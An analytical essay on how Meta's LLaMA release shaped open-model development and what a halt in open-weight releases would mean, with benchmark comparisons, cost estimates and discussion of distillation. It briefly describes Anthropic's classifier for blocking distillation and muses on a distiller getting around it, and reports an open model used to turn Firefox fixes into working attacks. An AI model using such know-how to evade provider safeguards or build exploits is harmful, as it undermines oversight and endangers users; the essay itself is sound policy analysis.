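Weak models probably limited some kinds of misuse before LLaMA. GPT-J was weak at programming, so it would have been a poor assistant for writing malware. It would also have struggled with the long, consistent conversations that romance scams require. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a shift from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use by attackers, which suggests that better models attract more misuse.

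For short posts and comments, however, weak models are a poor explanation. GPT-2 was good enough to write comments for the Idaho consultation in 2019, and GPT-J was good enough to write a tenth of the posts on a busy forum in 2022. Low demand fits the evidence better. Propagandists also need other things, which are often scarcer than text. OpenAI noted in its February 2026 report that some generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and that the popularity of the accounts seemed to matter more than the text. An operation with few popular accounts therefore gains little from more text.

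Demand also depends on how easy a tool is to use. Before ChatGPT, a fraudster who wanted to use GPT-J had to know that it existed, get it running and work out how to get useful text from it. Goldstein and colleagues listed the arrival of easy-to-use tools as one of the main unknowns, separate from how capable the models would become.

Poor detection could have hidden many small cases. A spammer who ran GPT-J at home left no log with any AI company, and readers could not reliably recognise the text. OpenAI began its regular public threat reports only in February 2024. Even when a platform removed a network of fake accounts, it might not have known that a model had written the posts. But a campaign large enough to matter politically would probably have left other traces, such as coordinated accounts, so poor detection explains the lack of recorded small cases better than the lack of large ones.

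The small number of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that keeping GPT-3's weights private prevented much propaganda. The lack of strong open models more plausibly held back malware and long automated conversations, but nobody seems to have measured how much of either people would have attempted with them.

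## Before and after LLaMA

Within three weeks of LLaMA's release in February 2023, people were running it on laptops and phones, and Stanford researchers had turned it into a chatbot for less than $600. Nothing similar had happened with GPT-J or OPT. One possible explanation is that outsiders had mainly lacked a good base model. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that frontier laboratories should have to release small open models, calls the response to LLaMA a "natural experiment". Its evidence includes about 15,800 citations of Meta's paper and 7.7 million downloads of the most popular version.

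Such counts can't establish how much difference LLaMA made, because the effect of the release is

effect = activity after the release − activity in the same months without it

and nobody can observe the second quantity. A before-and-after comparison uses the earlier months in its place, which works only if little else changed. But OpenAI launched ChatGPT 86 days before Meta announced LLaMA, cut its API price tenfold five days afterwards, and released GPT-4 on March 14.

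### How LLaMA differed from earlier models

Meta trained four LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on far more text than developers usually gave models of that size. By the 6ND estimate, training the 13-billion-parameter version took

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 7.8 × 10²² operations

Training LLaMA-13B took about a quarter of GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³ operations. The reduction in the resources needed to run the model was larger. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, LLaMA-13B's weights take up 26 GB, compared with 350 GB for a model of GPT-3's size. At 4 bits, LLaMA-13B takes up 6.5 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. It also needs about a thirteenth as many operations as GPT-3 to generate each token.

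GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and LLaMA-13B on 77. EleutherAI had already trained a small model, GPT-J-6B, on roughly 67 tokens per parameter. But LLaMA-13B had more than twice as many parameters as GPT-J and was trained on more than twice as much text, so its training took over five times as much compute.

Touvron and colleagues compared LLaMA-13B with the scores that OpenAI had published for GPT-3 in 2020:

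| Test | GPT-3 | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a passage | 60.5 | 78.1 |
| ARC, easier science questions | 68.8 | 74.8 |
| RACE, middle-school reading exams | 58.4 | 61.6 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 43.9 | 46.9 |
| WinoGrande, pronouns | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| NaturalQuestions, facts, with 64 examples | 29.9 | 31.9 |
| RACE, high-school reading exams | 45.5 | 47.2 |
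| ARC, harder science questions | 51.4 | 52.7 |
| HellaSwag, likely continuations | 78.9 | 79.2 |
| PIQA, everyday physical tasks | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science | 57.6 | 56.4 |

LLaMA-13B beat the original GPT-3 on nine of the eleven tests, but the median difference was only 2 points in its favour, and one test, BoolQ, accounts for about half of the total lead. It is fairer to call LLaMA-13B about as good as the original GPT-3 than to call it better. OpenAI's newer models were still well ahead of it.

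The amount of text doesn't fully explain LLaMA's quality. DeepMind's formula, which predicts a model's error from its size and its number of training tokens, gives almost the same figure for GPT-NeoX-20B (2.04) as for LLaMA-13B (2.02). Yet GPT-NeoX-20B scored only 33.6% on MMLU. DeepMind derived the formula from models trained on other data, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but the choice of text probably mattered too. About four-fifths of Meta's training data came from web pages, and Meta selected most of these for their resemblance to the sources Wikipedia cites. EleutherAI had relied more on specialised collections such as academic papers and code.

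Training LLaMA-13B took about 135,000 A100 GPU-hours, a sixth of what OPT-175B needed. At about $2.20 an hour, the price implied by Cottier's estimate for OPT, that would cost about $300,000, which a well-funded start-up could have afforded. Copying the model would have cost a start-up far less than Meta spent developing the whole LLaMA family. Touvron and colleagues estimate that development occupied 2,048 GPUs for about five months, which would cost roughly $15 million at the same price.

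### From the release to Llama 2

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24 and invited researchers to apply for the weights. Someone posted a download link on 4chan on March 3, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called LLaMA the most powerful model of its kind then available to the public. The licence still ruled out commercial use, but Meta could no longer control who had the weights. Meta said it would continue its open research (Fortune, 2023).

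On March 10 Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, published llama.cpp, free software that runs LLaMA on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. It relies on *quantisation*, which stores each weight less precisely. The program replaces a weight w with a small whole number q and a scale s:

w ≈ s × q

With 4 bits, q can take only 16 values. Each block of 32 weights has its own scale, so an unusually large weight distorts only the others in its block. The scales take up somewhat more memory on top of the 6.5 GB needed for LLaMA-13B's 4-bit weights.

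Progress over the next few days was fast. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* records that on March 12 another programmer released a tool that installed LLaMA with a couple of commands. On March 13 someone had llama.cpp running on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token, and a day later it ran on an older Pixel 5 at one second per token.

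Stanford published its chatbot, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), on March 13. The team started from the 175 hand-written tasks of Self-Instruct and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 examples for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on those examples for less than $100. New Atlas reports that in the team's own comparison, on requests such as writing emails, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times. The test was small, and later work found that models trained this way copied the style of OpenAI's answers better than their accuracy.

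Vicuna followed on March 30. A group of university researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-13B for around $300 on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) claimed "more than 90%" of ChatGPT's quality. This figure came from an evaluation the team called "fun and non-scientific", in which GPT-4 scored each chatbot's answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10. Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. This ratio does not mean that Vicuna could do 92% of what ChatGPT could, and GPT-4 tends to favor long answers.

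In early April Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal memo arguing that open models built on LLaMA were eroding the company's lead, according to Fortune (2023). The memo leaked on May 4. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, noting that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. The memo shows how strong the models looked to an informed observer, but its best-known chart came from the Vicuna test, so it adds little independent evidence of the models' quality.

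In May researchers at the University of Washington released QLoRA, which made it much easier to fine-tune the largest LLaMA. QLoRA combines quantisation with *low-rank fine-tuning*, or LoRA, a method that Microsoft researchers had published in 2021. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction to it, written as the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a d × d matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × d. In LLaMA-13B, d is 5,120, so W holds 26.2 million numbers. With r = 8, B and A together hold about 82,000, or 0.3% as many. Training software normally must store several extra values for every number it adjusts, so adjusting fewer numbers saves a great deal of memory.

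QLoRA also compresses the unchanged weights to 4 bits. This reduced the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, which fits on a single professional graphics card. After a day's training, the resulting chatbot scored 99% of ChatGPT's total on Vicuna's test, though that result reflects the design of the test as much as the chatbot's ability.

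Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, this time with a licence that allowed most companies to use it commercially.

### What download counts show

Data on how much changed usually comes from Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses the site's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025. It excludes repeated downloads by the same user on the same day and examines the most popular models in detail. The table gives shares of those models' downloads.

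| Type of model | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generators | 21.0% | 11.0% | 20.3% |
| Diffusion models, mostly for images | 0.1% | 20.0% | 19.5% |
| Models fine-tuned by LoRA or similar methods | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| Quantised models | 0.0% | 1.1% | 12.2% |
| Models from companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 37.0% |

Text generators' share of downloads almost halved in 2023, whereas one would expect it to have grown if LLaMA had transformed the whole open ecosystem. The number of text generator downloads may still have risen if total downloads grew enough. Longpre and colleagues date the great change in the ecosystem to late 2022, when Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, attracted thousands of small developers. Many of the LoRA models in the table were add-ons for generating images in a particular style.

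Hugging Face's records also understate LLaMA's early spread. People got the first version from Meta or through the leaked link, so those downloads don't appear in the data. Small variants that few people downloaded are missing too, because the table covers only the most popular models. The records show no clear jump in early 2023 that could be credited to LLaMA, but given these gaps, that doesn't mean LLaMA had little effect.

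Any rise in the number of models also has to be compared with the earlier trend. *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (2023) found that monthly model uploads had already been growing exponentially for years, so a chart that starts in February 2023 would show rapid growth even if Meta had released nothing.

Counts of *derivative models*, made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging existing models, come closer to showing what people built. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped the family relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The ten largest families grew slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off, as new products often do. The model with the most direct descendants was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. Hugging Face recorded accurate creation dates only from March 2022, so the reliably dated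 data covers less than a year before LLaMA.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has better data on language models, but its series starts in November 2023, so it doesn't cover the period before LLaMA. The series does show how long developers stay with a base model. Meta's models accounted for 25% of new derivatives in November 2023. Two months later, European models, mainly Mistral AI's, accounted for 58%. Meta recovered to a peak of 44% in August 2024, after releasing Llama 3.1, but had fallen to 11% by February 2026, when Alibaba's Qwen models had 69%.

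Developers evidently switch quickly when a better base model appears, so most of those who built on Llama would have used another model if a comparable one had existed. A count of models built on Llama therefore overstates what would be missing without it. Meta has since lost its lead, but models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the range that began with LLaMA-7B, still account for a third of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked.

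### Activity among researchers

The most careful attempt to isolate LLaMA's effect uses GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, compared about 6,400 language-model researchers with about 4,800 people who worked on popular software unrelated to AI. He measured their weekly contributions, such as changes to code, over 21 weeks around the release. The estimate is a difference in differences:

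effect = change among language-model researchers − change among the other programmers

Subtracting the second change removes the effects of anything that affected all programmers, such as holidays. Habibi found that the researchers' activity rose by 40 to 140%, depending on the method and the period. It fell sharply in the first week, perhaps because people were trying out the new model, and then climbed for several weeks. He saw no comparable jump after GPT-4, and he still found an increase, though a smaller one, when he used only data from before GPT-4's release.

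We have three reasons to doubt the size of this effect. Habibi averaged each person's percentage change, which gives a lot of weight to people who had done almost nothing before. Going from one contribution in eight weeks to one a week, for example, counts as a 700% increase. When he used plain counts, the average rise was 0.78 contributions per week. Another of his models gives a figure of 1.13, which is probably the ratio of activity after the release to activity before it. If so, the increase was only 13%.

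The choice of researchers is a larger problem. Habibi identified them from a list of papers he downloaded in January 2024, so the group includes people who published their first language-model paper after LLaMA came out. Many of them would have written more code in the spring of 2023 than in the winter simply because they were working on that paper.

The third difficulty is that the comparison period began after ChatGPT's launch. Researchers who turned to language models because of ChatGPT may have needed a few months to start producing code, and the non-AI programmers would not have shared that change. Habibi found that the researchers' activity was already rising somewhat faster than the programmers' before LLaMA. Adjusting for a steady trend barely changed his results, but that adjustment would not remove an effect that accelerated. He acknowledges that the data do not support strong causal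 claims. The study is some evidence that LLaMA stimulated research, but it gives little idea of how much.

### ChatGPT and the methods already available

Some open projects clearly began because of ChatGPT, not LLaMA. LAION, a German non-profit, started Open Assistant in December 2022 and recruited thousands of volunteers to write and rate conversations for training a chatbot. On March 10, 2023, a week after the leak, the American company Together released a chatbot based on GPT-NeoX-20B and trained on 43 million instructions. Both projects must have started with the older base models in mind.

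The methods behind Alpaca and its successors were also public before LLaMA. Researchers had published LoRA in 2021, ways to compress large models in 2022, and Self-Instruct in December 2022. In the memo, Sernau gave low-rank fine-tuning much of the credit for the surge in open models. Meta raised the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA's MMLU score from 63.4% to 68.9%, close to ChatGPT's 70.0%, just by following Google's published recipe for instruction tuning.

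Demand and methods were not enough on their own, however, since older models did not produce comparable results. Dolly showed that GPT-J could become a passable chatbot, but when LLaMA and Pythia, a model similar to GPT-J, were given the same fine-tuning, LLaMA won twice as many comparisons on open-ended requests. People could have run GPT-J on a laptop long before, since its weights would have taken only about 3 GB at 4 bits, but few seem to have thought it worth the trouble.

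Flan-T5 came out four months before LLaMA, under a licence that allowed commercial use, and scored about 8 points higher on MMLU than LLaMA-13B, but it didn't set off a comparable rush. It had been trained largely on tasks with short answers, whereas the new users wanted a model that could hold a conversation and write at length. LLaMA's advantage over earlier open models was therefore largest in conversation and long-form writing, for which ChatGPT had just created demand.

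Stable Diffusion is a partial test of this reasoning. The start-up Stability AI and its academic partners released the image generator's weights in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It ran on an ordinary gaming graphics card, and diffusion models rose from under 1% of Hugging Face downloads to 20% within about a year, according to Longpre and colleagues. An open model that is good and small enough can attract a large community without ChatGPT. But Stable Diffusion also arrived just after closed products had created demand for it, because OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and the image service Midjourney had already shown the public that year what image generators could do.

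The most plausible explanation is that LLaMA and ChatGPT each made the other more important to open developers. Without ChatGPT, far fewer people would have known what to do with LLaMA, and there would have been no shared conversations to train Vicuna on. The same people would have built chatbots on GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia if LLaMA hadn't existed, but many of the results would probably have disappointed them. It therefore makes little sense to ask what percentage of the boom LLaMA caused.

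### How soon others would have caught up

Even if LLaMA was essential to the boom in March 2023, its absence would have mattered only until another developer released something as good. Several groups released candidates within months:

| Model and developer | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Link to LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, EleutherAI | early 2023 | up to 12 billion | 300 billion | none |
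| MPT-7B, MosaicML | May 2023 | 7 billion | 1 trillion | its developer aimed to match LLaMA-7B |
| Falcon-40B, Technology Innovation Institute | May 2023 | 40 billion | 1 trillion | training started before LLaMA's release |
| RedPajama-INCITE, Together and partners | May–June 2023 | 3 and 7 billion | up to 1 trillion | copied LLaMA's mix of training data |

Pythia, which EleutherAI designed for studying how models change during training, could not have replaced LLaMA, as the experiment with four base models showed.

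In April 2023 Together and its partners responded directly to LLaMA with RedPajama, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens collected from the same seven kinds of source that the LLaMA paper had listed. The project could hardly have existed in this form without Meta's paper, but it did not need Meta's weights. If Meta had published the paper and kept the weights private, they would have had an even stronger reason to reproduce the model. Researchers at Berkeley then used the RedPajama data to train OpenLLaMA, a reproduction of LLaMA with a permissive licence.

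MPT-7B is harder to classify. MosaicML compared it with LLaMA-7B and said the two were equally good. But the company had been selling a service for training such models since September 2022 and needed a demonstration, so it would probably have trained a similar model even without LLaMA. Training MPT-7B took nine and a half days and cost about $200,000.

Falcon-40B is the best evidence that LLaMA was not the only route to strong open weights. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded research centre in Abu Dhabi, started training it in December 2022, before anyone outside Meta could have studied LLaMA. By the 6ND estimate, its training took 2.4 × 10²³ operations, about three times as many as LLaMA-13B's. Meta's Llama 2 paper lists an MMLU score of 55.4% for Falcon-40B, well above LLaMA-13B's score and slightly below that of the second-largest LLaMA.

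LLaMA may still have influenced the decision to release Falcon openly. The institute first demanded royalties from companies that earned more than $1 million from the model, then dropped the condition within about a week. By then it was competing for users with other free models. Without LLaMA, it might have kept the royalties or sold access through an API.

On this evidence, without LLaMA, trailing actors would have waited about three months longer for an open base model of its general quality, and those who needed a small model would have waited longer still. Falcon-40B takes up 80 GB at 16 bits and 20 GB even at 4 bits, more than most laptops could hold in memory. The new 7-billion-parameter models did worse than LLaMA-7B on harder questions. According to the Llama 2 paper, LLaMA-7B scored 35.1% on MMLU, while MPT-7B scored 26.8% and Falcon-7B scored 26.2%, both close to the 25% expected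 from guessing.

In September 2023, seven months after Meta released LLaMA, Mistral AI released a 7-billion-parameter model that clearly beat LLaMA-13B. But two of Mistral's founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had helped build LLaMA at Meta. They would have had that experience even if Meta had kept the weights private, but perhaps not if it had never started the project. A delay of three to seven months is therefore a reasonable guess, and the longer end is more likely for people who wanted to run a model at home.

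For companies that followed the licence, the direct loss would have been even smaller. They could not use the first LLaMA in a product, and they could use MPT-7B and Falcon before Llama 2 came out. They did benefit indirectly from the software that hobbyists and researchers wrote for LLaMA, because much of it soon worked with other models.

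## How well the period predicts the effect of a halt in open releases

Before LLaMA, trailing actors had no competitive open models. They rented closed models through APIs, did well with open models on narrow tasks such as sorting texts, and fell behind on general tasks such as programming and conversation. If the lack of competitive open models caused this pattern, a halt in releases by the major developers should bring it back.

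The forecast holds only if a halt includes every major releaser and leaves trailing actors with weak models and no way to train or copy better ones. Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek in China still publish weights, as do Amazon and Thinking Machines in the United States. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that Nvidia and Reflection, also in the United States, do too. But Alibaba has kept its large Qwen 4 model behind an API, and Google has released no new series of its open Gemma models since April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

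### The stock of released weights

In June 2020 the best text generator anyone could download was GPT-2. If open releases halted today, people would start from a much better position because they would keep the weights they already had. No developer can recall downloaded weights, as Hugging Face found with GPT-4chan.

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, which was better than any model outsiders could rent before LLaMA, scored about 126 at its launch. Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025. Epoch AI classifies Kimi K2.6's weights as unrestricted, whereas the licences for OPT-175B and the first LLaMA prohibited commercial use.

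A company that already uses an open-weight model to draft letters or answer customers would lose nothing on the day of a halt. The model would slowly go out of date because it would lack information about later events and new programming tools, but the company could supply some of that through retrieval or further training. The shortage of 2020, when only OpenAI and Microsoft had a model that could write a decent letter, would not return.

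Harmful uses of existing models would also continue after a halt, because anyone who had downloaded a model could keep using it. In October 2026 Epoch AI's researchers used Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. They did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

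Hardware would be less of an obstacle after a halt than it was in 2022, when OPT-175B needed at least five data-centre cards. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. A halt would slow this catching up, because it depends on developers releasing better small models. People could still compress the larger models they had, and each new generation of cards would run them more cheaply.

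### How far behind open models are now

At the start of a halt, open models would trail closed ones by much less than the 23 months between the launch of GPT-3's API and the release of OPT-175B. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months since January, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day, its researchers took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. When they required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months.

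The most recent estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses a different index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Open models do worse on some specific skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index of cybersecurity tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the earlier GLM-5.2 on two kinds of cybersecurity task. It did about as well on narrow tasks as a closed model from four months before, but on long exercises in simulated networks it only matched one from seven months before.

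| Test | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's long cybersecurity exercises | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test | best available, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
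| Artificial Analysis's general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Artificial Analysis's general index | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 6 months |

How far open models appear to lag behind closed models can depend heavily on the test. On Artificial Analysis's index, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, on which the same model only matched GPT-4, which was by then more than a year old.

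Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise more for public ones. Closed developers also sometimes hold back their best models, and these do not count towards the frontier.

Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months even without a halt, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese developers to rent advanced chips and because closed developers have made their models harder to copy. It does not explain how it arrived at the nine-month figure, so the figure is best treated as a guess.

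### A year without releases

Raschka's figures include a small example of what a halt would do. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3, because no better open model had been released in those 29 days. If trailing actors never improved on the models they had, a one-year halt would lengthen a four-month lag to 16 months, which is still shorter than the 23-month wait for OPT-175B. A halt would have to last about 19 months to match that wait.

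The gap can also be calculated in points on Epoch AI's index:

gap after t years = g + r × t − a(t)

Here g is the gap when the halt begins, r is the number of points the frontier gains per year, and a(t) is the number of points trailing actors have added to the released models by then. Suppose that r is 14, close to the recent pace. (GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, differ by 9.4 points, or about 13 a year.) A four-month lag then corresponds to

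g = 14 × 4/12 ≈ 4.7 points

If trailing actors add nothing, the gap after one year is

4.7 + 14 = 18.7 points

Epoch AI also measured the gap in points directly and found an average of 8, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Starting from 8 points, the gap would reach 22 after a year. The two starting points differ mainly because the four-month estimate counts an open model as caught up once the closed model's lead is no longer statistically clear. At 14 points a year, the stricter six-month lag corresponds to 7 points, much closer to the measured gap.

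A gap of about 20 points is large, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released nine months earlier. In spring 2023, Falcon-40B was about 22 points behind GPT-4. A year without open releases could leave open models about as far behind the frontier on this index as Falcon was, although they would be far better than Falcon. This comparison is rough because 20 points may not mean the same thing at different levels of the index.

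Both results are upper bounds if the starting gap and the frontier's pace are right. Trailing actors can always keep using the old weights, so a(t) cannot be negative, and anything they add makes the gap smaller. But the gap could exceed 22 points if the frontier sped up, or if public benchmarks understate the present difference.

### Training a replacement

How much trailing actors could add depends partly on what training costs. The cost of the computing time for a final training run is approximately

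cost = Q × P ÷ (3,600 × S × U)

where Q is the number of operations, P is the hourly price of a card, S is its top speed in operations per second, and U is the fraction of that speed the team achieves. Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, has a top speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the usual 16-bit format. The table applies the formula to Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, assuming that a team achieves 40% of that speed and pays $2.50 an hour.

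| Model | Operations in training | Estimated cost of the same run on H100s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | $0.5 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $6 million |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $10 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | $17 million |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | $116 million |

These rough estimates scale directly with the rental price. DeepSeek's own figure for the final run of DeepSeek-V3 was $5.6 million, so the assumptions are at least reasonable. The estimates exclude salaries, data and trial runs. Cottier's multiple of two to five for a whole project's compute would put DeepSeek-V4-Pro at $34–85 million.

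Repeating GPT-3's training run would thus cost about half a million dollars, compared with Cottier's estimate of $12 million for the original. The run would have taken most of a year on EleutherAI's 96 A100s, but would take about three months on 96 H100s. Far more organisations can now do this. In 2023, the young companies MosaicML, Baichuan and 01.AI all trained models with more than 10²³ operations, a threshold that few developers outside the large technology companies had passed by 2022.

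After a halt, however, reaching GPT-3's level would be pointless because anyone could still download a much better model. A trailing actor would have to improve on models like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which took about 31 times as much compute to train as GPT-3. Many companies could afford the chips for that, but far fewer employ people who know how to train such a model.

Trailing actors could also continue training a model they already had instead of training a new one from scratch, as NovelAI did with Erato. For a company with a specific use in mind, this would often be the better investment. In 2021, weak base models limited what such training could achieve, but the models available now would limit it less.

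Many companies that could afford to train a GPT-3-like model before LLaMA had little reason to, because OpenAI sold access cheaply. The same would probably be true during a halt as long as several suppliers competed on price. According to PYMNTS, DeepSeek and MiniMax recently cut their prices, and MiniMax claims a reduction of 70%. Open models released before the halt would also limit what API owners could charge for tasks those models do well. If API owners refused customers or raised prices for harder tasks, more companies would have a reason to train their own models. They might do so together, as BigScience did, but share the weights only among themselves.

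### Copying closed models

Imitation, which companies usually call distillation, could be a cheaper way to improve the released models, especially now that it can transfer reasoning as well as style.

Closed developers now try to prevent distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that new measures have cut the data distillers collect from its Claude models by about 90 to 99%. Anthropic mainly protects the reasoning that Claude writes before its answer, because distillers value it more than the answer. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic controls how reasoning data moves between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to recognise and block extraction attempts, and bans or limits persistent offenders, whom it also charges for blocked requests.

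Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The company says it mistakenly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but admits it has turned away a lot of revenue.

The size of the reduction is uncertain because the figure comes from Anthropic, which calls its evidence early and can count only the extraction it detects. If a distiller found a way around the new classifier, Anthropic would see a fall in copying even if none had occurred. A large reduction could also leave a distiller with enough answers to train on. DeepSeek trained its six smaller reasoning models on about 800,000 answers, and a campaign that previously collected 8 million could still collect 800,000 after a 90% cut.

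Nobody outside the companies knows how much today's open models depend on imitating closed ones. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of copying Claude while developing GLM-5.3, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. If Anthropic is right, open models' present four-month lag depends partly on access to closed models, so an effective crackdown on copying would widen the lag even if nobody stopped releasing weights.

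During a halt, trailing actors could still train their own models on the outputs of the strongest model already released. Open models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out their full reasoning, and no company can stop people from collecting it. This would be a good way to make smaller, cheaper models, but it would do much less to close the gap with the frontier, because the released model would not improve.

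### Reinforcement learning and agents

Trailing actors can use reinforcement learning to improve a model even without a stronger one to copy, at least on problems whose solutions a program can check. The gains depend on the base model, but people would still have many strong base models to choose from after a halt.

The newer enhancement is the *agent*, a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reading the results. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. They also claim that no one had used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. But if they are roughly right about the newer models, a halt now would leave people with much more useful software than a halt in early 2025 would have.

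Agents could also make a small difference between base models more important. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is

pⁿ

A model that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and one that gets 98% right completes it 13% of the time. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so the difference should usually be smaller. Still, this compounding of errors would help explain why AISI found a longer lag on long exercises than on narrow tasks.

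None of this work shows how much trailing actors could improve a fixed set of models over several years. The experiments before LLaMA suggest that people would keep finding improvements for a long time, as Google did with the three-year-old T5. But most improvements that work on an open model also work on a better closed one. If the closed model's owner adopts them too, trailing actors get more useful systems but do not close the gap.

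### For and against the analogy

Much of the case for the analogy rests on how strongly results depended on the base model, and there is no obvious reason this dependence would have changed. If closed developers kept improving their base models while trailing actors kept the old ones, the gap would probably grow most on long and difficult tasks, as it did before LLaMA.

API owners also control how their models are used much as they did then. OpenAI could force Latitude to filter AI Dungeon's stories at short notice, and Anthropic can now ban accounts and hide its models' reasoning. Customers have more suppliers than in 2020, but a user whose purpose all of them forbid would have to rely on weights already released. A few years into a halt, such users could be as far behind the frontier as NovelAI's users were when the service ran on GPT-Neo.

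The analogy may also be too optimistic about trailing actors, because they learned a lot from what the leading companies published. Cottier estimated in the Rethink Priorities study that another developer would have needed about six months (90% interval: 1 to 18 months) to discover either GPT-3 or its scaling laws if the papers on them had stayed private. He called the wider process a "diffusion cascade", in which published datasets, software and methods help other developers build similar models. A halt that covered only weights would let this process continue. If developers also stopped publishing their methods, trailing actors would be worse off than they were in 2020.

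But the period is a single episode, and the methods for using weak models were still immature. For most of it, people lacked techniques that are now routine, such as Self-Instruct's method of generating training data with a language model. What they built on GPT-J in 2021 is therefore a poor guide to what they could have built on it with today's methods, and an even poorer guide to what they could do with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

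Demand was also low before ChatGPT, so some products, such as a chatbot on GPT-J, were probably missing only because nobody had thought of them or expected anyone to want them. If open releases halted today, millions of people would already know what language models can do, and companies would have strong reasons to get more out of the models already released.

These differences make the analogy weakest for ordinary uses such as drafting, conversation and routine programming, which the released models already handle. The analogy is more useful for tasks that only the newest closed models can do, because for those tasks trailing actors would again have to choose between an API and a clearly worse model. The number of such tasks would depend on how long the halt lasted and how fast closed models improved.
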